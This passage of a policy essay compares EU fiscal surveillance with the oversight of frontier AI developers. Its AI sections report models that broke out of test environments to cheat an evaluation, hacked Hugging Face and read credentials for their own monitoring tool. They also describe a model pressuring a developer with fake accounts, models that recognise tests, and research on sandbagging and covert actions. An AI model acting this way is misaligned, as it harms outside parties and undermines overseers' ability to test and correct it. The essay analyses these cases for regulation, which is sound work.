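No single year's overshoot comes near 0.3% of GDP, but the running total passes 0.6% in the third year. The running total is the sum of the overshoots in euros divided by the latest GDP, so it is a little smaller than the sum of the yearly percentages.

Underspending builds up a credit that offsets later overspending. In a hypothetical example in the Council's specifications, a country with a 2% limit underspends for three years and builds up a credit of 0.39% of GDP, then overspends for two years, which brings the balance almost exactly to zero. A government with a credit still faces a report if it overspends by more than 0.3% of GDP in one year, but the Commission takes the credit into account in that report.

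The account is more lenient than it looks because it tracks growth rates. If the country in the first example overspends once and then keeps to 3.0% growth, its spending stays above the original path by a similar amount every year. It has to borrow or raise that extra money each year, but the Commission records the overshoot only once. The running total therefore shows roughly how far spending is above its path, but is a poor measure of how much extra debt has built up.

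Under *Council Regulation (EC) No 1467/97* (1997), as amended in 2024, exceeding either limit leads to a Commission report only if the state's debt is above 60% of GDP and its budget is not close to balance. The Council treats a deficit of up to 0.5% of GDP as close to balance. For a state with debt below 60%, the Commission keeps the account only for information.

According to The Portugal News (2025), the Commission expected in November 2025 that Portugal's net expenditure in 2026 would be 26% higher than in 2023, against a permitted 23.4%. That put the cumulative overshoot at 0.7% of GDP. The Commission still graded Portugal's draft budget as compliant that month, possibly because Portugal was one of 16 states with an exemption for higher defence spending. Forecasts can't trigger a report through the control account, because only final figures count. When the European Commission (2026)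 reviewed the figures in June, it found no state whose debt it had to examine on these grounds. No case has yet reached the corrective arm through the control account, and nobody knows how firmly the Commission and the Council will treat the first one.

The balance also resets to zero whenever the Council endorses a new plan. The old account stays open until the Commission has figures for the old plan's last year, but its balance doesn't carry over. A country that changes government just before reaching 0.6% could therefore start again from zero.

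### Grades for draft budgets

On 24 November 2026 the European Commission published its opinions on 17 draft budgets for 2027. The Brussels Times' *EU forecasts sharp fiscal challenges by 2027, urges action on skills shortages* (2026) lists the results, and the Commission's *Commission outlines priorities to boost EU competitiveness* lists the previous year's.

| Grade | November 2025 | November 2026 |
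|---|---|---|
| Compliant | Cyprus, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Greece, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Luxembourg, Portugal, Slovakia | Cyprus, Estonia, France, Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal, Slovakia |
| At risk of non-compliance | Croatia, Lithuania, Slovenia | Finland, Germany |
| At risk of material non-compliance | Malta, Netherlands | Croatia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, Netherlands, Slovenia |

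Bulgaria, the seventeenth country in 2026, got no grade because it was waiting for a new path under its excessive deficit procedure. The Commission also assesses states that sent no draft budget. Federalna's *Evropska komisija upozorila 11 članica EU-a zbog prekoračenja budžetskih pravila* (2026) also lists Czechia and Romania as at risk and Spain as at material risk, which brings the number of warnings to 11.

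The grades measure how far a country is from its agreed path, which is different from how dangerous its fiscal position is. France and Italy are both in the corrective procedure, yet both of their draft budgets passed. According to Agence Europe, the commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis said in 2025 that the Netherlands had "an overall solid fiscal position" but was at risk of material non-compliance. Bonini (2026) notes in *I Paesi fautori dell'austerità ora violano le regole* that Finland, Germany and the Netherlands, long vocal supporters of strict budgets, now exceed their limits, while countries they used to criticise comply.

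According to EUbusiness' *States urged to act on EU policy priorities and control public finances* (2026), the Commission invites governments with either of the two lower grades to take "the necessary measures" before their budgets become final. The euro area's finance ministers then discuss the opinions. The grade itself carries no penalty. It isn't obvious that the invitation works, since all five countries with one of the lower grades in 2025 had one again in 2026, and three of them had moved from the middle grade to the worst. The warnings may still have prevented larger overshoots, but a comparison of two years can't show whether they did. A poor grade matters little for Luxembourg, Lithuania and the Netherlands anyway, because their debts are well below 60% of GDP and the control account can't trigger a report against them.

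The opinions are still useful because the Commission publishes them while parliament can amend the budget. They rate the budget on a scale that journalists can report in one line. No AI regulator gives an equivalent opinion on a developer's plans before a large training run.

### What AI developers have to report

The nearest equivalent in the EU is the AI Act's two-week notification requirement. The two weeks can start as soon as the provider knows that a model will meet the compute threshold, so the AI Office can learn about the model before training ends.

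The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary document that providers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Each signatory writes a safety framework that sets out its risk levels and planned safeguards, and gives it to the AI Office. Before putting a model on the market, it also submits a model report covering the tests, the remaining risks and why it considers them acceptable, and it must keep that report up to date. After a serious incident, it must send the AI Office a first report within two to 15 days, depending on the kind of harm. The deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches is five days.

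California asks for a similar set of documents, including quarterly summaries of risks from internal use. These summaries fill a gap left by rules that start when a product goes on sale, because a developer may use its strongest model internally for months before releasing it.

On paper, then, developers report at least as often as governments do. The larger difference is in who can read the reports. A government's plan and progress report are public, and Eurostat publishes the spending figures, so an outside economist could recalculate much of the control account. Developers' full model reports go to the AI Office, and their internal-use summaries go to California's Office of Emergency Services. Outsiders mostly see what the companies choose to publish. The AI Office also has little capacity. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the staff of its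 evaluation unit at 36.

### Whether developers keep their commitments

The broadest evidence comes from promises that companies made before any of these laws applied. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on whether they had publicly shown that they were keeping their 2023 commitments. The average score was 52%, and the highest was OpenAI's 83%. For protecting model weights against theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. These scores are better evidence of what companies disclose than of what they do, because a company with a low score may have done the work without publishing it, particularly in security, where companies have reasons for secrecy.

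Timing has also been a problem. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but didn't publish the model card, a short account of the model's tests and limits, until about three weeks later. The delay probably harmed nobody, but a report published after a release can't inform anyone's decision about it.

The first dispute under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking the law with its model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied it and said a statement in the model's safety report was meant to clarify ambiguous language in its Preparedness Framework. The department Fortune asked would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

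Disagreements of this kind are rarer in the fiscal system. The Commission and a government can argue about the value of a tax change, but they agree on what 3.0% means. When a developer writes its own commitment in loose terms and interprets them afterwards, an outsider can't easily tell a breach from a misunderstanding. A regulator that wanted to keep a record would first have to get any ambiguous terms rewritten, preferably before a model came close to the threshold they describe.

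### The OpenAI models that entered Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, the flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased experimental model, had broken out of a secure test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Kahn and Forlini's *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (2026) reports that the models were trying to cheat on an evaluation. They reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, as Stan describes. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that a day earlier OpenAI had published details of a separate case, in which it paused an unreleased model that had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

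By the end of July, OpenAI had found that the models had reached more outside organisations than it first reported, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). According to a later technical report, covered in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the models had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, taken full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also entered OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their models also broke into real systems during tests.

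Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the incident from a company blog post, and called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports the criticism and describes those powers, which include demanding documents and access to models. The powers took effect on 2 August, 12 days after the disclosure. OpenAI's duties as a provider had already applied for a year, but the Commission could not enforce them until that date.

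It is also unclear which reporting rule the breach fell under. The Code of Practice's five-day deadline covers serious cybersecurity breaches, but a provider could dispute how far it applies to an unreleased model under test. Under SB 53, loss of control of a model is a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. The statute also covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls, but not in tests designed to bring out that behaviour. A company could honestly conclude from these definitions that it had nothing to report under SB 53. Benifei's complaint is therefore partly about the rules, which should cover the escape itself, whether or not anyone gets hurt.

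A company's account of an incident may change after its first report, just as fiscal statistics are revised after publication. Under the Council's specifications, a revision can change the cumulative balance but doesn't alter past decisions. An AI regulator could likewise update its record when a company corrects an incident report, without counting the correction as a new offence. Otherwise companies would have a reason to wait until they were certain, and the first report would come too late to help other potential victims.

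### What an AI control account could record

The obvious entries in the record are late reports, tests that a developer promised but skipped, and safeguards that were missing when a model reached the threshold requiring them. The EU's fiscal account is an attractive precedent because it adds up small lapses. No regulator will open a case over one model report that arrives three weeks late. A fourth late report in a year, from a company that has also skipped two tests, deserves some attention, but the regulator can see that pattern only if someone has recorded the earlier lapses.

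Budget overruns can be added together because euros are interchangeable. Overspending by €2 billion on pensions adds as much to the debt as overspending by €2 billion on roads, and underspending by €2 billion the next year offsets either. An AI developer's lapses have no common unit, and any points system a regulator invented would equate lapses that aren't comparable. If, for example, a late report scored one point per day and a missing safeguard against biological misuse scored 100, a hundred days of lateness would count as much as the missing safeguard, which hardly anyone would accept. Raising the safeguard to 10,000 points would only create other absurd equivalences, and a company would soon learn which duties it could neglect for few points.

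The effect of leaving out one safeguard also depends on which others are in place. If two independent filters each let through 10% of dangerous requests, together they let through 1%. Leaving out one filter raises the figure to 10%, an increase of nine percentage points. Leaving out the other as well lets everything through, a further increase of 90 points, which is ten times as large. Real safeguards also aren't fully independent. OpenAI's models obtained credentials for the tool that was supposed to monitor them, so one failure could have disabled another safeguard.

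Credits make even less sense. A government that saves in good years has more room to spend in bad ones, but extra cybersecurity tests on one model don't make up for a skipped biological test on the next. A skipped test also leaves a gap in the record because nobody knows how large the deviation was, whereas Eurostat always gets a final spending figure eventually.

A workable version would probably keep separate tallies, each in its own unit: days of lateness across all reports, the share of promised tests completed before release, and days in use without a required safeguard. Entries within each tally can be added together reasonably well. The two fiscal limits could also be adapted so that either one serious lapse or a series of small ones would lead to a formal review. The cut-off points would be somewhat arbitrary, as 0.3% and 0.6% are.

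Two features of the fiscal account would need changing. The balance resets to zero with each new plan, and a developer can publish a new framework whenever it wants, so entries should stay on the company's record for a fixed period even if the framework changes. The account would also need to treat disclosure differently, because a government's overspending shows up in the statistics whether or not the government admits it, whereas the public often learns of an AI incident because the developer reports it. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, praised OpenAI's cooperation after the breach. If the regulator gave the same weight to an incident that a company reported promptly as to one that a journalist uncovered, the companies with the cleanest records might be those that disclosed the least.

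## Checking reported figures: public accounts and AI systems

A running record of deviations is only as reliable as the figures that governments or developers supply for it. The EU built its fairly elaborate system for checking government figures mostly after governments had misled it. AI regulators are starting with far fewer means of checking developers' figures.

### How Eurostat checks a deficit

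The size of a government's deficit depends on which bodies count as government and when their spending is recorded. The European System of Accounts (currently ESA 2010) sets the same rules on both for every member state. Regions, social security funds and many publicly owned companies count as government, so a finance minister can't shrink the deficit by moving spending to a region. Spending is recorded when the obligation arises. If a public hospital receives medicines in December and pays for them in March, the cost belongs to the earlier year. Unrecorded health costs featured in scandals in both Greece and Spain.

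Each government reports to Eurostat twice a year, before 1 April and 1 October. The tables cover the previous four years and the plan for the current one. They come with a questionnaire, a separate table on government support for banks, and a round of clarifications between Eurostat and the national statisticians (European Commission, 2019). In 2026 Eurostat published the autumn results on 21 October, so it had about three weeks to check the figures of 27 states, which is enough time to ask about odd entries but not to audit a country's books.

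Eurostat visits countries to check their figures more closely. It reviews sources and methods in regular dialogue visits, and makes rarer methodological visits when it suspects a serious problem. If it still has doubts, it can publish a reservation about the data or amend the figure itself. Reservations and amendments each have a regular heading in the European Commission's reviews of data quality, such as its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2016)164* (2016).

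Bulgaria is the latest country to receive a reservation. According to Eurostat's *Euro area government deficit at 3.0% and EU at 3.1% of GDP* (2026), Eurostat and Bulgaria are still discussing how to record some operations of the state road agency, which Bulgaria currently counts as adding 0.6% of GDP to its 2025 deficit. Mediapool's *Евростат* (2026) reports that the deficit went from 3.5% to 4%. The official explanation, reported in ДУМА's *Евростат отчете бюджетен дефицит от 4% от БВП на България* (2026), is that the government that took office in May 2026 inherited unrecorded spending at the agency. The reservation let Eurostat publish on time and warn readers in the same release. An AI regulator could similarly publish the conclusion of a developer's model report with a note on which parts it doubts.

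Eurostat checks past figures, but a government can also mislead by forecasting too much growth, which makes next year's deficit look harmless until the year is over. EU law therefore requires euro governments to base their draft budgets on economic forecasts that an independent body, usually a national fiscal council, has produced or endorsed. *Over-optimistic official forecasts and fiscal rules in the eurozone* (Frankel and Schreger, 2013) found that euro governments were especially optimistic when their deficits were already above 3%, and that the bias was smaller in countries where an independent institution provided the forecasts.

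### Greece's 2009 deficit

After Greece's election in October 2009, the new government announced that the year's deficit would be more than three times its predecessor's forecast. Revisions kept raising that figure for another year.

| Date | 2009 deficit (% of GDP) | Where the figure came from |
|---|---|---|
| January 2009 | 3¾ | Commission forecast |
| Before the October election | 3.7 | Outgoing government's forecast |
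| October 2009 | 12.5 | New government's forecast |
| Early 2010 | 12.7 | Revised estimate |
| April 2010 | 13.6 | Eurostat |
| November 2010 | 15.4 | Eurostat, after a methodological visit |

The European Commission (2009) noted earlier "fiscal slippages" when it made its January forecast, so it knew that Greek budgets tended to overrun. EUobserver's *EU report slams Greece over false statistics* (2010) gives the October revision. MNI (2010) gives the April revision, when EU officials already thought the deficit might turn out even higher.

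The European Commission's *Report on Greek Government Deficit and Debt Statistics* (2010) accused the authorities of "deliberate misreporting". Neos Kosmos lists five items, including written-off swaps (a kind of financial contract), EU grants and the debts of public hospitals, each involving hundreds of millions of euros. Greek GDP was then a little under €240 billion, so the jump in the reported deficit from 3.7% to 12.5% of GDP was worth about €20 billion. The five items can explain only a small part of that. Recession, overspending before the election and poor records probably account for most of the rest, so a supervisor who looked only for lies would have missed most of the problem.

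Eurostat had already placed a general reservation on the Greek data because of "significant uncertainties" about them. Greece had admitted in 2004 that it had understated earlier deficits, and the EU responded in 2005 with rules that provided for dialogue and methodological visits. But governments then refused to give Eurostat anything like an auditor's powers. They widened its access to national accounts only in 2010, after the second scandal. In February 2010, the Commission opened a legal case against Greece over its duty to report reliable statistics, according to European Sources Online.

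Deadlines had not ensured accurate figures. The European Commission (2011) noted that every member state sent its autumn 2010 figures on time, but Greece had to send another set on 10 November, after the methodological visit. An AI regulator that scores developers on punctual reporting may learn little about whether their reports are accurate.

In both Greece and Bulgaria, the bad news about public finances came out under a new government, which had reason to blame the old one. AI companies have no regular change of leadership like this. The nearest substitute is probably an employee who speaks up, and SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks. The person who corrects the figures may also need protection. Andreas Georgiou, who ran the Greek statistics office when the reported deficit reached 15.4% of GDP, spent years as a defendant in Greek courts, although Eurostat had accepted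 his numbers.

### Moving borrowing out of the deficit

A government can also make its deficit look smaller without lying. The debt changes each year by the deficit plus whatever else the government borrowed for:

change in debt = deficit + stock-flow adjustment

Suppose a government borrows €1 billion and puts it into a state-owned company. If the money covers the company's losses, it counts as spending and raises the deficit. If it buys shares that should earn a normal return, the government has exchanged one asset for another, and the deficit stays the same. The debt rises by €1 billion in both cases, but the government has an incentive to describe a rescue as an investment because that keeps it out of the deficit.

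According to Eurostat's October figures, total government debt in the EU rose by €836 billion in 2025, while the combined deficit was €592 billion. The other €244 billion, or 1.3% of GDP, was stock-flow adjustment. Much of that has legitimate causes, since governments also borrow to build up cash or to lend, and exchange rates change the value of foreign-currency debt.

Von Hagen and Wolff (2006), in *What do deficits tell us about debt?*, examined whether the rules had changed governments' behaviour and found that, under the Pact, governments had used stock-flow adjustments to hide deficits. The effect was strongest for the part of the deficit caused by a weak economy, which makes sense because cutting spending hurts most in a recession. This statistical pattern can't show that any particular transaction was meant to hide a deficit.

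They could find the pattern only because government debt provides a second set of figures. A euro left out of the reported deficit still shows up in the debt. Reported training compute can be partly checked in the same way, against chip purchases, electricity bills and cloud invoices. But if a test misses a dangerous ability, no other record will show it, at least until somebody uses it.

### Fines for false statistics

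Since 2011 the Council has been able to fine a euro member up to 0.2% of GDP for misrepresenting its deficit or debt, intentionally or through serious negligence.

In July 2015 the Council fined Spain €18.93 million because the region of Valencia had left health spending out of its accounts for years. Such fines start at 5% of the misreported amount, and the Council then adjusts them for factors such as intent and cooperation. Valencia had left out about €1.9 billion, so the Council started at about €95 million and reduced the fine to a fifth of that. In May 2018 the Council fined Austria €26.82 million because the state of Salzburg had misreported its debt. Austria's statistics office had known of a possible problem for about ten months before telling Eurostat.

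Spain went to the European Court of Justice, arguing in part that the investigators could not be impartial because the Commission had used Eurostat staff who had already visited Spain about the same data. The Court dismissed the case in December 2017. The ruling matters for any specialised regulator, because the people who know the figures well enough to investigate them are often the ones who have already been checking them.

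Two governments have paid fines under the Pact for misreporting statistics, but none has paid one for running an excessive deficit. Ministers probably find false reporting easier to punish because they don't have to decide whether a colleague's economic policy was reasonable. In both cases a regional government was at fault, which also made the fines less embarrassing for the ministers. The fines were small. Spain's was about 1% of the sum that Valencia had failed to record.

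There is a good case for copying this separation in AI law, and legislators have partly done so. SB 53 bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they made them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The AI Act allows fines for giving the Commission incorrect information. Under such rules, a regulator can act on a false report without proving that the model was dangerous. The requirement of intent or serious negligence seems worth copying too, so that honest mistakes go unpunished.

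### Counting training compute

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines let providers estimate training compute from either chip use or the model's size and data, as long as the estimate is accurate to within 30%.

The allowance is mostly for utilisation, the share of a chip's theoretical speed that it reaches in practice. If a developer assumes 40% but the chips averaged 50%, the true total is a quarter higher than the estimate. A provider could therefore report 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith for a model that took up to 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold. The same margin would be very wide for public accounts, because a reported deficit of 3% could then be anything from 2.1% to 3.9%.

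The error comes from sloppy measurement, so more careful work can remove it. It doesn't matter for most frontier models, because they are far above the threshold. For models near the threshold, an inspector with access to the logs could reduce it.

### What a capability test can establish

A capability test, by contrast, gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, while a regulator usually wants to know the upper bound. If the model fails a task, the tester knows only that it failed with those instructions, those tools and that amount of time. Someone else may get it to succeed with a better prompt or another week of fine-tuning.

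Repeated attempts are a simple example. Suppose a model solves a difficult problem 5% of the time. A tester who tries once will most likely record a failure, but someone who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^50), and one success is enough for some crimes.

Testers therefore try hard to draw out a model's best performance, which can involve switching off its safeguards. Unlike a budget audit, this creates a risk that the model will affect people and organisations outside the test. In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was its normal practice then, and that the model ran without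 its usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case the model used fake accounts to press a real developer into approving malicious code.

Nine in 43 is about 21%, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. Having few runs is a bigger problem when the behaviour is rare. If a model did something harmful in 1% of runs, a tester who ran it 43 times would have a 65% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

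Test results also go out of date. The "time horizon" used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete by how long they take a skilled person. One of its creators wrote in METR (2026) that time horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months after the first paper, and that many people overstated how precise the measurements were. At that pace, time horizons double about every three and a half months, and the best model in a six-month-old assessment has less than a third of the current leader's time horizon.

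METR (2026) argues for assessing whole companies at regular intervals instead of checking single models at release. That would be closer to Eurostat's fixed schedule, and it would cover models that a company uses internally and never sells.

### Models that recognise a test

Governments respond to measurement, as the stock-flow adjustments show, but a budget can't change just because a statistician is looking at it. A language model, however, may behave differently in a test, and there is now quite a lot of evidence that models can often tell when they are being tested.

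In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and real use, and asked models to tell which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92. The models tested are no longer the leading ones, so current models may well do better.

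Test results can mislead if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found evidence that this happens. They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as hiding information from its users, and the rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it was probably being tested. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers made the model more aware of this, and more common when they made it less aware. The researchers therefore could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests.

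The same question came up after the British test. XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they examined, but disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were aware of the test. The newer models are safer to deploy if training explains the improvement, but if awareness explains it, nobody knows how they will behave outside a test.

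Models can also behave worse in tests than in use, because a model that treats its situation as unreal may do things that it would avoid elsewhere. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems after being told that they were in a simulation. A bad test result therefore doesn't translate directly into behaviour in use either.

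Sandbagging, where a model hides an ability, would do the most damage to capability thresholds. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether it could be detected. One team prepared five models, training some to underperform under certain conditions, and a second team couldn't reliably identify which ones. Methods based only on the models' answers failed when a model imitated a weaker one well enough. Further training worked better, and even a single correct demonstration of the task brought the hidden ability back. But training sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so a higher score afterwards didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything.

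People had trained these models to sandbag, so the experiment shows that testers could miss sandbagging, but not that current models do it by themselves. The result is still fairly encouraging for a regulator mainly concerned with how capable a model is, because the remedy recovers the ability whether or not the model was hiding it. But the regulator would need permission to train the model, which few outside evaluators have.

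In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that its models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes. In March, METR (2026) had already raised the possibility that test awareness had weakened Anthropic's alignment assessment of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6.

### Judging whether safeguards are good enough

Safeguards are even harder to reduce to a number that someone can add up. A developer can report what share of harmful requests its filter blocked in a trial, but whether that share is adequate depends on who will attack the filter, what other safeguards back it up and how bad a failure would be. Competent people can disagree about each of these.

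The best recent example of an outsider making this judgement is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic had argued that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims that nobody intended. The three METR researchers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the conclusions did not change.

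Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect an increase in risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

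It makes sense to trust limited capability more than safeguards, which have to work against attempts nobody has seen yet. If a model can't carry out a catastrophic plan, it matters less whether it would try or whether monitoring would catch it. But tests establish only a lower bound on a model's abilities, so they can't show that such a plan is beyond it. The argument also becomes outdated, because capability changes faster than the other factors.

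A second review suggests that it may be expiring in at least one area. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research, which Anthropic had updated since its previous report. The fiscal equivalent is an auditor who accepts that a country is solvent but thinks its deficit may already exceed the limit.

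METR (2026) had reached a similarly split verdict in May, when it reviewed the same section of Anthropic's February report. It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own evaluations. On the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". The error was small and nobody suggested bad faith, but outside checks are meant to find such errors, and the survey was small enough for one answer to matter.

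Sometimes preparing for an auditor is enough to reveal an omission. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had reached real systems, and found three. Anthropic says that in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it discovered a batch that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

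Anthropic had the transcripts, but its interpretation of them changed. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, and later backed away from this. Anthropic's own assessment in September judged the models' behaviour misaligned. Eurostat and a finance ministry can also disagree over how to classify a payment, but they have a manual of several hundred pages to settle it.

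### Who the auditor works for

Anthropic changed its terms for outside evaluators in October 2026. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that the company was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. Anthropic had also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff received company hardware, office space and nearly the same tools as Anthropic's risk team, and that Anthropic has no veto over what they publish about risk.

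Anthropic keeps the right to remove confidential material. METR used this closer access to produce its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR responded with a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is a sensible compromise, but readers have to take the conclusions largely on trust.

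SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside. METR also has too few people, and any authority it has at Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. A bank can't remove the supervisors who work inside it, which weakens Dario Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to bank supervisors.

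The objection about authority seems stronger than the one about friendships. METR has published findings that embarrassed Anthropic, which is some evidence that it isn't captured. It also has its own measurements to compare with the company's, and its March review used both these and material from Anthropic (METR, 2026). But a good record under voluntary terms can't show what would happen if METR concluded that a valuable model was unsafe.

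Voluntary access also tends to produce different evidence for each company. The closest thing to a common examination so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. It looked at the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels that would at least help readers judge how much an audit is worth. The lowest level is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous verification that should remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. On such a scale, a review of a company's own report would rank well below a review by people with access to its systems, even if both reached the same conclusion. Financial auditors make a similar distinction between a review and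 a full audit.

Under the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model without the company's voluntary cooperation when documents aren't enough to judge compliance, or when it wants to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from its scientific panel. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. These powers are closer to Eurostat's than anything else in AI law, although Eurostat checks every member state twice a year and the AI Office can choose its cases.

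### How far the comparison holds

| | Public accounts | Frontier AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Common accounts | ESA 2010 defines the deficit for all 27 states | FLOP is a common unit, but each developer defines its own capability levels |
| History of the measure | Decades of figures, with revisions | A few years at most; METR's time horizon dates from 2025 |
| Access | Eurostat can visit and ask for the accounts behind a figure | Mostly by agreement with the developer; the AI Office can demand it |
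| Who employs the auditor | Public bodies, at EU and national level | Often an outside organisation that the developer chose |
| Reaction to being measured | Governments reclassify spending, but money doesn't behave differently | Developers can prepare for a test, and models can recognise one |
| Risk from the check itself | Practically none | A test can harm outsiders |

Most of the entries for public accounts would have looked much worse twenty years ago. The Treaty set the 3% figure in 1992, and governments were still making their numbers look better than they were long afterwards. A Commission review in 2007, which Parltrack summarises, found problems with accounting rules and the quality of some data, even before the second Greek scandal. The EU applied its fiscal rules throughout this period using mediocre statistics, so it's fair to ask why AI regulators should wait for better measurements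 than finance ministers had.

AI regulators probably shouldn't wait for scientific progress before checking developers' reported figures. Much of the improvement in fiscal statistics came from access, independence and a penalty for lying, and AI regulators could have all three now. These would help most with checking compute and whether a developer did what it promised. They would help less with capabilities, because a tester with full access to a model's weights still can't determine the most the model could do, whereas a statistician who can see the whole ledger can finish the count.

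## From a suspected breach to deadlines and fines

A government with a confirmed deficit above 3% of GDP is in breach of the EU's rules only if the finance ministers decide that it is. Article 126 of the Treaty sets out the steps before and after their decision, and the regulation on the corrective arm, last amended in 2024, adds most of the time limits. The AI Act gives the Commission comparable powers over AI providers but sets a much looser order for using them.

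### The Commission's report and the relevant factors

A case begins with a Commission report on the suspected breach. In it, the Commission must weigh what the Treaty calls "relevant factors", circumstances that make the breach seem more or less serious. In its regulation, the Council of the European Union lists the risks from the state's debt, the size of any departure from its spending path, the state of the economy, progress with promised reforms, and extra investment in defence. The government can raise other factors, which the Commission must expressly consider. The Commission may count a slump, but not a boom, in the government's favour.

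These factors are less useful to states with high debt. If debt is above 60% of GDP and the case concerns the deficit, the factors can influence the Council's finding only when the deficit is still close to 3% and the excess is temporary. With a deficit of 5%, for example, the factors could help a government with debt of 40%, but not one with debt of 110%.

The Economic and Financial Committee, made up of senior officials from finance ministries, the Commission and the European Central Bank, has two weeks to give an opinion on the report. If the Commission still considers the deficit excessive, it proposes a finding to the Council. The Council normally decides within four months of the April or October reporting date.

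### Deadlines and effective action

Together with the finding, the Council issues a recommendation with two deadlines. The government has at most six months to take effective action, or three if the situation is serious. The deadline for bringing the deficit below 3% is later and can be years away. The Council also sets a corrective spending path, which works like the ordinary net expenditure path but must bring the deficit below 3%.

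Two deadlines make sense because a government can pass a credible budget within six months but usually can't remove a large deficit in that time. The Council can therefore find out fairly early whether the government is trying. An AI regulator could likewise set a short deadline for a funded plan to build a missing safeguard and a longer one for finishing it, as long as the developer restricted the model in the meantime.

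To judge whether the action is effective, the Council considers the government's public report, how the government is carrying it out, and other decisions the government has announced in sufficient detail. The report must set targets for spending and revenue and describe the measures to meet them. The government may ask its national fiscal council for a separate, non-binding opinion. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) adds follow-up reports every six months until the case closes.

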